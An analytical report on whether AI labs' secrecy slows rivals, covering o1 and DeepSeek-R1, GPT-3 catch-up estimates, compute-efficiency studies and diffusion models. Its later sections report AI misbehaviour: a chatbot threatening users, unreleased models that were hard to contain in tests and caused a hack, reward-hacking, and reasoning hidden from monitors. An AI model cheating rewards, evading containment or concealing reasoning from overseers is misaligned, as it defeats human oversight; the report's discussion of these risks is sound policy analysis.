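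For closed rivals, the lag fell from about a year for GPT-4 to just over three months for GPT-5. It is unknown whether the lag rose or fell between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because finding out would require knowing when a rival first had a better model than GPT-4 in private. The shorter lags don't show that secrecy had no effect, since rivals might have caught up even sooner if OpenAI had published its methods.

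## How did rivals reproduce reasoning models when the method was withheld?

The period after OpenAI released its first reasoning model is the best test of whether secrecy slows rivals. Two of the labs that followed published their methods within five months, so outsiders can see how those labs built their models as well as compare dates and scores, which is all they can do for GPT-4.

### What OpenAI announced and what it hid

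On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning for the model's ability. Its two charts show that the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the compute used to think about each problem. The charts give no figures for the compute, so rivals could see that more of it helped but not how much they would need.

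OpenAI didn't disclose the learning algorithm, training questions, rules for rewarding answers or model size. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead, citing "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Monitoring meant reading the reasoning for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. OpenAI thought this would work only if the model could write freely, so it could not train the reasoning to follow its content rules, and it did not want users to see reasoning that might break them.

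Competition explains why OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning even from developers who accepted the risk, because a rival that collected enough of it could train its own model to imitate it. The need to monitor a model's reasoning is a good reason not to train that reasoning, and perhaps to keep it from the general public, but it doesn't explain withholding it from those developers. DeepSeek and Google had both released models with visible reasoning by the end of 2024, so a company could offer a reasoning model without hiding its reasoning.

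OpenAI's announcement still included o1-preview's chains of thought on several difficult problems, which gave rivals examples of the behaviour they were trying to produce. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that API customers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't see. However, customers could estimate the length of that reasoning from their bills.

### The followers

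| Model | Developer | Date | Days after o1-preview | Weights | Paper on the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | No | No |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 27 November 2024 | 76 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | No | No |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 22 January 2025 (paper) | 132 | No | Yes |

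DeepSeek (2024) said at launch that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. It scored 52.5% on AIME, against 44.6% for o1-preview, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, a DeepLearning.AI article, but trailed OpenAI's model on graduate-level science and logic puzzles. DeepSeek also published its own curve of accuracy against reasoning length, this time with numbers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000.

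The speed surprised some observers. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says its writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

Alibaba's model followed a week later. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it clearly inspired by o1. Alibaba released the weights but no research paper (ETCentric, *Qwen with Questions*, 2024), so it too initially kept its method private. Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model*, wrote that Google's model used techniques that o1 had pioneered. In documentation quoted in Willison's *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”* (2024), Google says only that it trained the model to generate its "thinking process". Google could have copied the idea from o1 or already been developing it.

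Some strong labs took longer. Anthropic released its first model with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview.

### How close R1 came to o1

The table compares R1 with three versions of OpenAI's model. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that challenge people with doctorates, and Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates its competitors.

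| Benchmark | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, September 2024 (unreleased) | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

The September figures come from OpenAI's announcement and the others from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek took its scores for o1 from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. The companies may have run the tests differently, and the Codeforces ratings depend on which contests each company used.

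DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check the answers, but not on some other tests. Its lead over o1 on AIME was worth about a fifth of one question, so the models effectively tied. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release and so couldn't have been in its training data, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0. On science questions, R1 scored below even o1-preview. It was also well behind o1 on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%) and on a test of editing code (53.3% against 61.7%).

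R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the full o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The 46-day gap understates how long DeepSeek took to catch up, because OpenAI had already reported 74.4% on AIME for an unreleased o1 in September. OpenAI therefore had most of the full o1's ability at least 130 days before R1's release. DeepSeek must also have had R1 for some time before releasing it, but nobody outside the company knows how long.

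OpenAI's head start was probably longer than either figure. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 Reuters linked Q* to Strawberry, the project that became o1. If that is right, OpenAI worked on the method for at least ten months before announcing it. Rivals then needed less than five months to publish comparable results. Keeping quiet about the project may have protected OpenAI's lead better than withholding the details after announcing it.

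### What rivals had to work with

OpenAI's most useful disclosure may have been that the approach worked. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) noted that earlier published work on reinforcement learning with language models had not produced competitive results. In August 2024, a research manager could reasonably have decided that a large project of this kind was a poor use of chips. In September, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74.4% of AIME problems, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, and its curves suggested that more compute would improve results further.

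Much of what rivals needed to try building a reasoning model was already public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. STaR, a method published the same year, trains a model on its own solutions when they reach the right answer. OpenAI had published PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, in 2017. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published an alternative that needs less compute, which it later used for R1.

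Some of the open research led DeepSeek to try methods that didn't work for R1. In 2023 an OpenAI team published a paper on judging each step of a solution separately. Its first author, Hunter Lightman, later worked on o1. DeepSeek tried this method and dropped it, along with tree search, which had worked for the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Du and colleagues succeeded without either method. OpenAI could have saved rivals these experiments by saying which methods o1 used, so secrecy probably did slow them down here.

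Rivals also needed a strong model to start from. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The models' AIME scores barely improved, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek got large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A lab with a weak base model might have gained little from o1's method even with full instructions.

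Labs with a good base model could experiment with little compute. DeepSeek's main run for R1-Zero used 512 chips for about eight days, and the reinforcement learning for R1 took another three or four days. Including the creation of training examples, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what DeepSeek had used for V3. A lab could fail several times and still finish within four months.

It is harder to show that researchers who changed jobs carried the method to the first followers. In mid-2025, Meta recruited several people who had worked on o1, including Trapit Bansal, but by then R1's method had been public for months. By the time the R1 paper was revised, at least five of its listed contributors had left DeepSeek, so departures were spreading that company's know-how too. Conversations between researchers at different labs leave no public record. They could have helped Google, which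 competes with OpenAI for the same people in California, more than they helped DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's outputs?

A company can also learn from a competitor's model by distillation, which means training its own model on the competitor's outputs. Labs routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

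DeepSeek's experiments show why a lab might want to hide its model's reasoning. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 800,000 examples produced with R1, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. The same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. If o1's raw reasoning had been visible, smaller labs could probably have built good reasoning models without working out the reinforcement learning. Once DeepSeek released R1 with its reasoning visible, they could train on R1's output instead.

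Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* recounts media reports from January 2025 that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used OpenAI models' outputs to train R1. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. The same month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed roughly 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and said that some of these were attempts to get Claude to write out its reasoning.

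Anthropic can see its own account records, so its figures deserve some weight. But outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved anyone's model. The 2026 accusations don't establish how DeepSeek trained R1 more than a year earlier.

DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. V3's base model did pick up answers from OpenAI's models through web pages, but those answers probably didn't come from o1. DeepSeek says the base model's data ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. The answers could have come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models.

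DeepSeek also applied its reinforcement learning method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone could have trained it on o1's outputs. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without using o1's outputs. But the trained model still scored far below R1's 79.8%, and the test can't rule out that o1's outputs contributed to R1.

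Two outside researchers found DeepSeek's denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but he thought other labs' replications showed that the recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek had sent the referees data from R1's training, so they had more evidence than the public does.

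Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* raises the possibility that V3's base model was good at guessing solutions partly because of other models' outputs on the web. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning reinforces good solutions that the model can already sometimes produce. If OpenAI's outputs made those solutions more likely at the start, they also contributed to R1-Zero's later gain on AIME, and nobody can separate their contribution from that of reinforcement learning without training another base model on data without those outputs. The evidence makes it likely that DeepSeek didn't need o1's outputs, but it doesn't settle how much the outputs of earlier OpenAI models helped.

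### Why this case may be unusual

o1's secret was easier to rediscover than most because a very simple method turned out to work. It needs a strong base model, a large supply of questions with known answers, and a program to mark the attempts. DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods within days of each other, and Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME, close to R1. They differed in the details. Moonshot, for example, added a second round of reinforcement learning to shorten the answers, which cut their length on AIME by about 20%, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, another article from DeepLearning.AI. A lab would find it much harder to guess the contents of a training dataset, or to reproduce years of work on running large clusters.

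Several labs also seem to have started before o1 came out. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital introduced an interview with three o1 researchers by calling the combination of language models and AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading labs. An investor's promotional page is weak evidence, but DeepSeek's algorithm from February 2024 also suggests an early start. DeepSeek may even have had the core method working before September. Its description of the Qwen2-Math-7B test may mean that the test took place before o1's launch, or only that Alibaba had released the model by then. Either way, the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 partly reflect work DeepSeek had already done, and a lab starting from nothing in September 2024 would probably have needed longer.

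Rivals' progress after DeepSeek published its method gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI's secrecy had slowed them. On 5 March 2025, 44 days after R1's release, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which it said performed comparably to R1 with about a twentieth of the parameters (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). Alibaba had been working on reasoning since at least the previous November, so R1's paper can't fully explain the result. But Sun told Nature, whose article Scientific American reprinted, that R1 might have inspired almost all the research on reinforcement learning for language models that year. Still, publishing the method didn't guarantee that rivals would catch up quickly. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, nearly three months after R1, neither of the models it made available was a reasoning model.

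## How much of a lead can secrecy explain?

To isolate the effect of secrecy on catch-up times, an analyst would need to know how fast rivals would have matched GPT-4 or o1 if OpenAI had published its methods, which nobody can observe. The most detailed estimates are for GPT-3. OpenAI published that model's method, so the unknown is how much longer rivals would have taken without it.

### What GPT-3's followers saved

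Cottier made these estimates in 2022, with 90% confidence ranges. The EleutherAI estimates are for GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that the group released in February 2022 when it couldn't get enough chips to replicate GPT-3.

| Information | Did OpenAI publish it? | Who benefits | Saving, best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Yes | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of compute cost | 1% to 20% |
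| Hyperparameters | Yes | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Training code | No | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code | No | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Dataset and the code to process it | No | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| The GPT-3 and scaling-law papers as a whole | Yes | The first rival to build a comparable model | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |

These figures are judgments. To reach the 8%, for example, Cottier first guessed that finding good hyperparameters accounts for 35% of the compute cost of such a project. A researcher who had trained large models put it at about 10%. Cottier averaged the two, giving the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, and got 16%. He then halved that because a replicator could have started from the settings of other published models. On a project costing about $6 million, he put the saving at $440,000.

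The time Meta saved is small next to the 23 months it took to release a model comparable to GPT-3. By Cottier's figures, Meta built OPT-175B in 78 days, 33 of them spent on training, and published it about four months later. Meta was late mainly because it didn't start the project for the first 16 months or so, and missing details couldn't have slowed the work before it began.

Rivals now start much sooner, so saving the same two weeks matters more. Two weeks is about 2% of a 23-month lag but more than 10% of the four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026.

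### The news that an approach works

The six-month estimate is much larger than the others because it covers more than technical details. It is Cottier's guess at how long another model as capable as GPT-3 would have taken to appear if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier paper on scaling laws.

Part of Cottier's evidence is that nobody announced a model comparable to GPT-3 until a year later, when the South Korean company Naver presented HyperClova. A year is more than long enough to build such a model, so the developers who followed had probably started after reading about GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" towards larger models at DeepMind.

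Cottier also estimated when the field would have expected a model trained with as much compute as GPT-3. His three methods gave dates 2, 12 and 25 months after GPT-3's publication, with a weighted average of 11 months. He lowered this to six months, partly because interest in language models was already growing and partly because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3's scale had been impressive but not surprising.

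Most of those six months probably came from learning that a far larger model was worth paying for. OpenAI still disclosed that kind of information about GPT-4 by publishing the model's test scores and a scaling forecast. Even in 2020, the paper drew little public attention to GPT-3. Google searches for the model stayed at 1% to 2% of their peak for six weeks after OpenAI published the paper. They rose sharply in July, when people with early access began to show online that the model could write working software. A lab that wants customers can hardly avoid revealing what its model can do.

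If GPT-3 is a good guide, the details withheld from the GPT-4 report would have saved rivals weeks, while the news it disclosed saved them months. But GPT-3 may be a poor guide, because its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, which OpenAI had already described, so rivals had little of its method to rediscover. If a model depends on several new methods, withholding them could delay rivals longer than Cottier's figures for GPT-3 suggest.

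### Chips, staff and other people's papers

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for teams trying to match GPT-3 was getting enough compute, and the next was finding people who could train a model across many chips. He estimated that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries (range 64% to 98%). EleutherAI's volunteers used chips that the cloud company CoreWeave lent them for free, and one main contributor thought there was a 40% to 50% chance that the group had the skills to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the hardware. With one possible exception, only teams of ten or more people at AI labs succeeded in matching GPT-3.

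Rivals could also learn from companies other than OpenAI. Meta and AI21 Labs, for example, built on Nvidia's Megatron code, which does much the same job as the training software OpenAI never released. Later, rivals could also learn from the long reports that DeepSeek and Meta published. The lags since GPT-4 therefore show what happened when some leading labs stopped publishing and others continued. These lags might have been longer if every lab had stopped.

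Rivals' budgets grew in the same years that the papers became less informative. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which passed GPT-4 after 16 months, used about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3. A company that can pay for that much compute will catch up sooner whatever the leader publishes. A simple comparison of lags before and after March 2023 would therefore either mistake the effect of larger budgets for an effect of secrecy, or miss the effect of secrecy because larger budgets offset it.

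Publishing a method doesn't necessarily help a lab with less compute catch up. Epoch AI points out that if two labs benefit equally from the same trick, a ten-fold gap in compute stays ten-fold. This applies when the trick is new to both. If the lab with more compute already uses a secret method that makes its compute three times as effective, its advantage is 30-fold. Publishing the method would bring that back to ten-fold, because the lab would still have ten times the compute.

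The effect of secrecy also depends on compute, because a lab needs chips to rediscover what another has withheld. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that validating a new method at scale may take much more compute than inventing it. Google could probably rediscover a withheld result with a few experiments, while a small lab may be unable to run those experiments at all.

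Compute alone doesn't determine who catches up. DeepSeek's V3 overtook Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a twelfth as much training compute.

### The "secret sauce" study

Three researchers at MIT have tried to separate these influences statistically. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute and test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), because a score can't go above 100% but log-odds can keep rising. They then fitted this equation:

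log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect is the improvement that all developers share over time. The company effect is how much better one developer's models do than other developers' models from the same period with the same compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model. A coefficient of 0.79 on compute means that ten times as much compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

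To make the other effects comparable, the researchers expressed them as multiples of compute. The period effect for late 2024 and early 2025 is 0.692, measured from the first year of the data. Dividing by 0.789, the unrounded coefficient, gives 0.877, and 10 to the power of 0.877 is about 7.5. Shared progress had therefore helped a typical developer as much as using about 7.5 times the compute would have.

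They also estimate that some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as a baseline group of small developers. The factor is about 60 for Microsoft and 2.3 for DeepSeek. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. A model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

The strongest models depend much more on scale. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first year of their data, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last year. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. They conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute, and that proprietary methods matter more for making small models cheap.

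### What the 80% to 90% can't settle

Compute explains why GPT-4.5 is better than Llama 2, but not why one well-funded lab trails another by three months. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all afford enormous training runs, so much of the difference between them may come from factors other than compute.

Even a modest secret could put a lab months ahead. If shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, about 19 months, then that compute halved roughly every seven months. A rival without a secret method that halves the compute would need about seven months of shared progress to catch up. A rich rival could avoid most of that delay by buying twice as many chips.

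Nearly all of that shared progress had also arrived by the end of the middle period, in June 2024. The estimated effect for the last period is no larger (0.692, against 0.702 for the middle period). This is roughly the pattern to expect if labs had begun to share less, but the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a slowdown from noise.

The term "secret sauce" also overstates how much of the company effect is due to secrecy. The effect covers everything a developer does consistently better, including its data, its engineering and its use of larger models as teachers. The smallest model from a major developer to reach a score of 15% was Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by trimming a larger model and training it on that model's outputs, and described the procedure in a paper, so the method wasn't secret. Minitron also appears to have needed little compute partly because the figure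 leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

The estimated company effects for the most secretive labs are very uncertain. OpenAI's corresponds to about 10 times the efficiency of small developers, but the 95% range runs from 0.2 times to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. These labs don't publish the parameter and token counts needed to measure the effects, so the researchers took estimates for 16 large models from LifeArchitect.ai.

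Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those 16 models and still found compute to be the main driver at the frontier. But that check has a problem of its own. Its best model is DeepSeek-V3, which they list at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 18 times too much, apparently because they counted all of the model's parameters instead of only those that process each token. This makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it is, so its factor of 2.3 is probably too low. It also exaggerates the role of compute in the check. At 0.79 for each ten-fold increase, the step up from Llama 2 70B is worth 1.5 in log-odds with their figure and only 0.5 with the corrected one, which is less than the 0.7 from shared progress. (Correcting the data would change the 0.79 as well.)

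The 5,000-fold growth in compute also depends on an odd starting point, Llama 2 70B. Training it took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what Google had used for PaLM in 2022, and GPT-4, released four months before Llama 2, was far stronger. Measured from PaLM 2 instead, using the leaked figures, compute would have grown about 550-fold.

The data also leave out reasoning models, because the study has no figures for the compute they use while answering. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was the most valuable method a lab is known to have withheld in those years. When the researchers added ten such models, including o1, compute was still the largest factor, but frontier progress depended less on it.

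Most of the analysis uses a single benchmark. When the researchers repeated it with difficult mathematics problems, compute again accounted for about three-quarters of the best models' performance, and company effects accounted for somewhat more than before. The finding that compute matters most at the frontier is therefore plausible, but the study can't show how many months OpenAI gained by withholding details of GPT-4.

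### How a steady lag can hide the effect of secrecy

Economist Li Gan has written down a simple rule for how a follower catches up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries during a future period when AI does much of the work of AI research. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month:

follower's progress = own research + diffusion rate × gap

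In Gan's full version, research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, but a simpler version with constant speeds is enough to show why lags are hard to interpret.

Suppose the leader advances 1 unit a month. The follower gains 0.5 units from its own research plus 1/12 of the gap. If the gap is 6 units, diffusion adds another 0.5, so the follower also advances 1 unit a month and the gap stays where it is. Because the leader covers 1 unit a month, a gap of 6 units is a lag of six months. In general, the gap settles at:

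settled gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research) / diffusion rate

Now suppose the leader stops publishing and the diffusion rate halves to 1/24. The settled gap doubles to 0.5 × 24 = 12 units, but the follower drifts towards it slowly:

gap after t months = settled gap + (starting gap − settled gap) × e^(−diffusion rate × t)

After two years the gap is 12 − 6 × e⁻¹, or about 9.8 months. An analyst who measured it after only one year would find a gap of 8.4 months and underestimate the eventual 6-month increase by more than half.

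If the follower also buys more chips or hires better researchers, and its own research rises to 0.75 units a month, the gap settles at 0.25 × 24 = 6 units and the lag stays at six months.

| Diffusion rate | Follower's own research | Lag at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.5 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/24 | 0.5 | 6 months | 8.4 | 9.8 | 12 |
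| 1/24 | 0.75 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/12 | 0.75 | 6 months | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3 |

An outside observer couldn't tell the first and third rows apart, because the lag is six months in both. But as the last row shows, a stronger follower would have cut its lag to 3.4 months after two years if the leader had still published. Secrecy therefore accounts for 2.6 of the six months, even though the lag hasn't changed. Neither a steady lag nor a falling one proves that secrecy had no effect. With own research at 0.9, the lag would settle at 2.4 months under the lower diffusion rate, compared with 1.2 under the higher one.

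A longer lag wouldn't prove that secrecy worked, either. If the leader sped up to 1.25 units a month while diffusion and the follower's own research stayed as in the first row, the gap would settle at 9 units, or 7.2 months at the leader's new speed.

### How much of a follower's progress is diffusion?

The model would give a real estimate if someone could measure the diffusion rate. In Gan's main scenario, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. This is not strong evidence that followers depend on leaders, because the number follows from assuming that the follower is six months behind and that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Both assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

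If the leader stopped, a follower that kept its speed would catch up in six months. If it takes 12 months instead, the follower must slow down, which in the model happens only because diffusion fades as the gap closes. So diffusion must account for most of the follower's progress at the start. In a simpler version with constant speeds, Gan puts diffusion's share at 94% for a four-month lag, 80% for six months and 58% for eight. He says this share isn't directly measured.

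Diffusion in this model also includes many routes besides papers, such as staff moves and distillation. If papers supplied a quarter of the diffusion in the example above and the leader stopped publishing altogether, the rate would fall from 1/12 to 1/16 and the lag would settle at eight months instead of six. If the other routes grew enough to compensate, the lag would stay at six months.

Researchers have to separate these routes to measure them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to withhold a model's weights, treats a model's spread as a single process, but suggests that later work could give leaks, theft, independent development and foreign releases separate rates. Doing the same for training methods would require dated records of when each lab learned of a technique and from where. Labs have little reason to publish such records, which would also help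 anyone suing them.

### Catching up without copying

Under Gan's rule, the follower learns faster when the leader is further ahead. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) looked for a similar pattern in data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They followed ratings in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. For each additional 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next model tended to gain 4.8 more points in that category.

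When the researchers split the gap into the developer's own weakness and the rival's strength, only the developer's weakness predicted larger gains. What looks like diffusion may therefore be a company putting more work into what its model does badly, where improvements are also easier to find. It can do that without learning anything about its rivals' methods.

This result doesn't rule out diffusion. The comparison adjusts for changes that affect a whole category in a given quarter, so it would miss the effect of a useful method that reached every developer at about the same time. But the result does mean that catching up isn't enough to show that knowledge has spread, so it can't show that secrecy has failed.

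Saturated benchmarks can also make a rival look closer than it is. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any score with a ceiling, the gap between two steadily improving developers eventually shrinks to nothing, even if one's compute grows exponentially faster. A model that gets 99% of answers right is only one point ahead of one that gets 98%, but it makes half as many mistakes. The paper estimates that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

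### An upper limit

Observed lags limit how much a withheld technical report can explain. Open-weight developers took a little over eight months to pass GPT-5, so if OpenAI had published everything about the model on the day of its release, they could have saved at most that long. They would have saved less, because a rival that reads a report still has to train a model. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. A developer starting a similar run on the day of the report would have needed about two months to train its model, which leaves at most about six months for secrecy to explain.

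By the same calculation, secrecy can explain at most about 14 of the 16 months that open-weight developers took to pass GPT-4. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 suggest that the true figures are well below these limits, since details of the method saved its followers only weeks. The leading closed labs now overtake one another within about three months. If a rival had to train a new model from the start, a report published on release day could hardly save it more than a few weeks. The report could save more time if the rival already had a strong base model and needed only a method for the later stages of training, as with reasoning models.

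These limits apply only to reports published alongside a model. They exclude any time rivals lose while a lab keeps a project secret before release, as OpenAI apparently did with o1.

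## Does withholding leave more time for safety work?

Some researchers defend secrecy because even a short lead could be useful for safety. A lab that keeps a powerful new method to itself has some months before a careless rival can build the same thing, and it can use that time to test its model and make it safer. If it publishes the method, rivals catch up sooner, and the lab risks losing its lead if it stops to run more tests.

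The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017). He thought openness would mostly do good in the short term, but worried about its effect once developers were near to building very advanced AI. Publishing code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities could then make the race so close that no developer could win it while using a safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance. But he thought openness about safety measures and developers' goals was plausibly good in the long term too.

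Let L be the leader's lead over its nearest rival and d the delay that extra safety work causes, both in months. The leader can do the work and still be first only if:

d < L

Secrecy leaves more time for safety work only to the extent that it lengthens a lab's lead, L. The leading closed labs now overtake one another within about three months, and withholding reports probably adds only a few weeks to that. If L is three months and publishing would cut it to two and a half, secrecy gives the lab two extra weeks for safety work.

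Ben Cottier, whose study of GPT-3's followers for Rethink Priorities supplied many of the earlier estimates, thought less open publication would be beneficial overall. He worried, among other things, that the leading developer also learns from others' papers, so openness can speed everyone's progress toward very powerful AI. But he thought it would be better to restrict compute than knowledge.

For the argument to hold, the lab must also slow down instead of using its lead to get further ahead, and its safety work must still do some good after rivals catch up.

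### How labs have used the time

Cottier thinks OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind the Gopher paper by about nine, partly to hold back wide access to a powerful model until people better understood its possible harms or could more easily reduce them. DeepMind used some of the time this way, since it released a separate paper on the risks of language models together with Gopher. He thinks both delays probably slowed rivals significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much. Both papers still described the method in detail, so a lab can gain time by delaying a paper without permanently withholding its contents.

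GPT-4 launched seven months after its training ended, and OpenAI said it spent about six of those months making the model safer. It asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, and reported that GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The figure compares two different models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra months. The safeguards also didn't carry over to every product. Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before the official launch, and the chatbot threatened some of its users.

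Leaving details out of the GPT-4 report can't have given OpenAI any of those six months for safety work, because they were over when it published the report. OpenAI had the time because few outsiders knew what the model could do. Leaving out the parameter count could only protect OpenAI's lead while it worked on later models.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is closer to what the argument describes. By limiting access to organisations that defend software, Anthropic gave them time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. They had at most five months before Z.ai's open-weight model caught up, even though Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview's weights and methods.

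More recently, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers hadn't intended, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. This is some evidence that labs with a lead will use part of it for safety work. But both labs were responding to problems that had already occurred, and a planned pause to study a new method would be a harder test.

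In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland summarised an outside assessment of the company (White, 2026). The assessment found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessors attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. A lab that keeps its best model private can therefore still use it to build the next one sooner, which leaves less time for safety work at each level of capability.

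### The unreleased models

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her Axios article, published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones.

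These labs have some time before rivals catch up, but their employees disagree about whether more time would be enough to solve the safety problems. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One problem is that more capable models get better at cheating to earn their rewards in reinforcement learning. Another is that models increasingly reach conclusions without writing out the reasoning that safety staff would check.

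OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills reports that unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face.

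Outsiders can't test the anonymous accounts, because they don't have the models. The companies' replies support the general concern but don't confirm the details.

### What a few months might be worth

How much safety a month of work buys is mostly guesswork. Gan includes a rule for it in the economic model that also describes how followers catch up. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the monthly danger of a catastrophe is:

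danger = (danger without that knowledge) × e^(−S)

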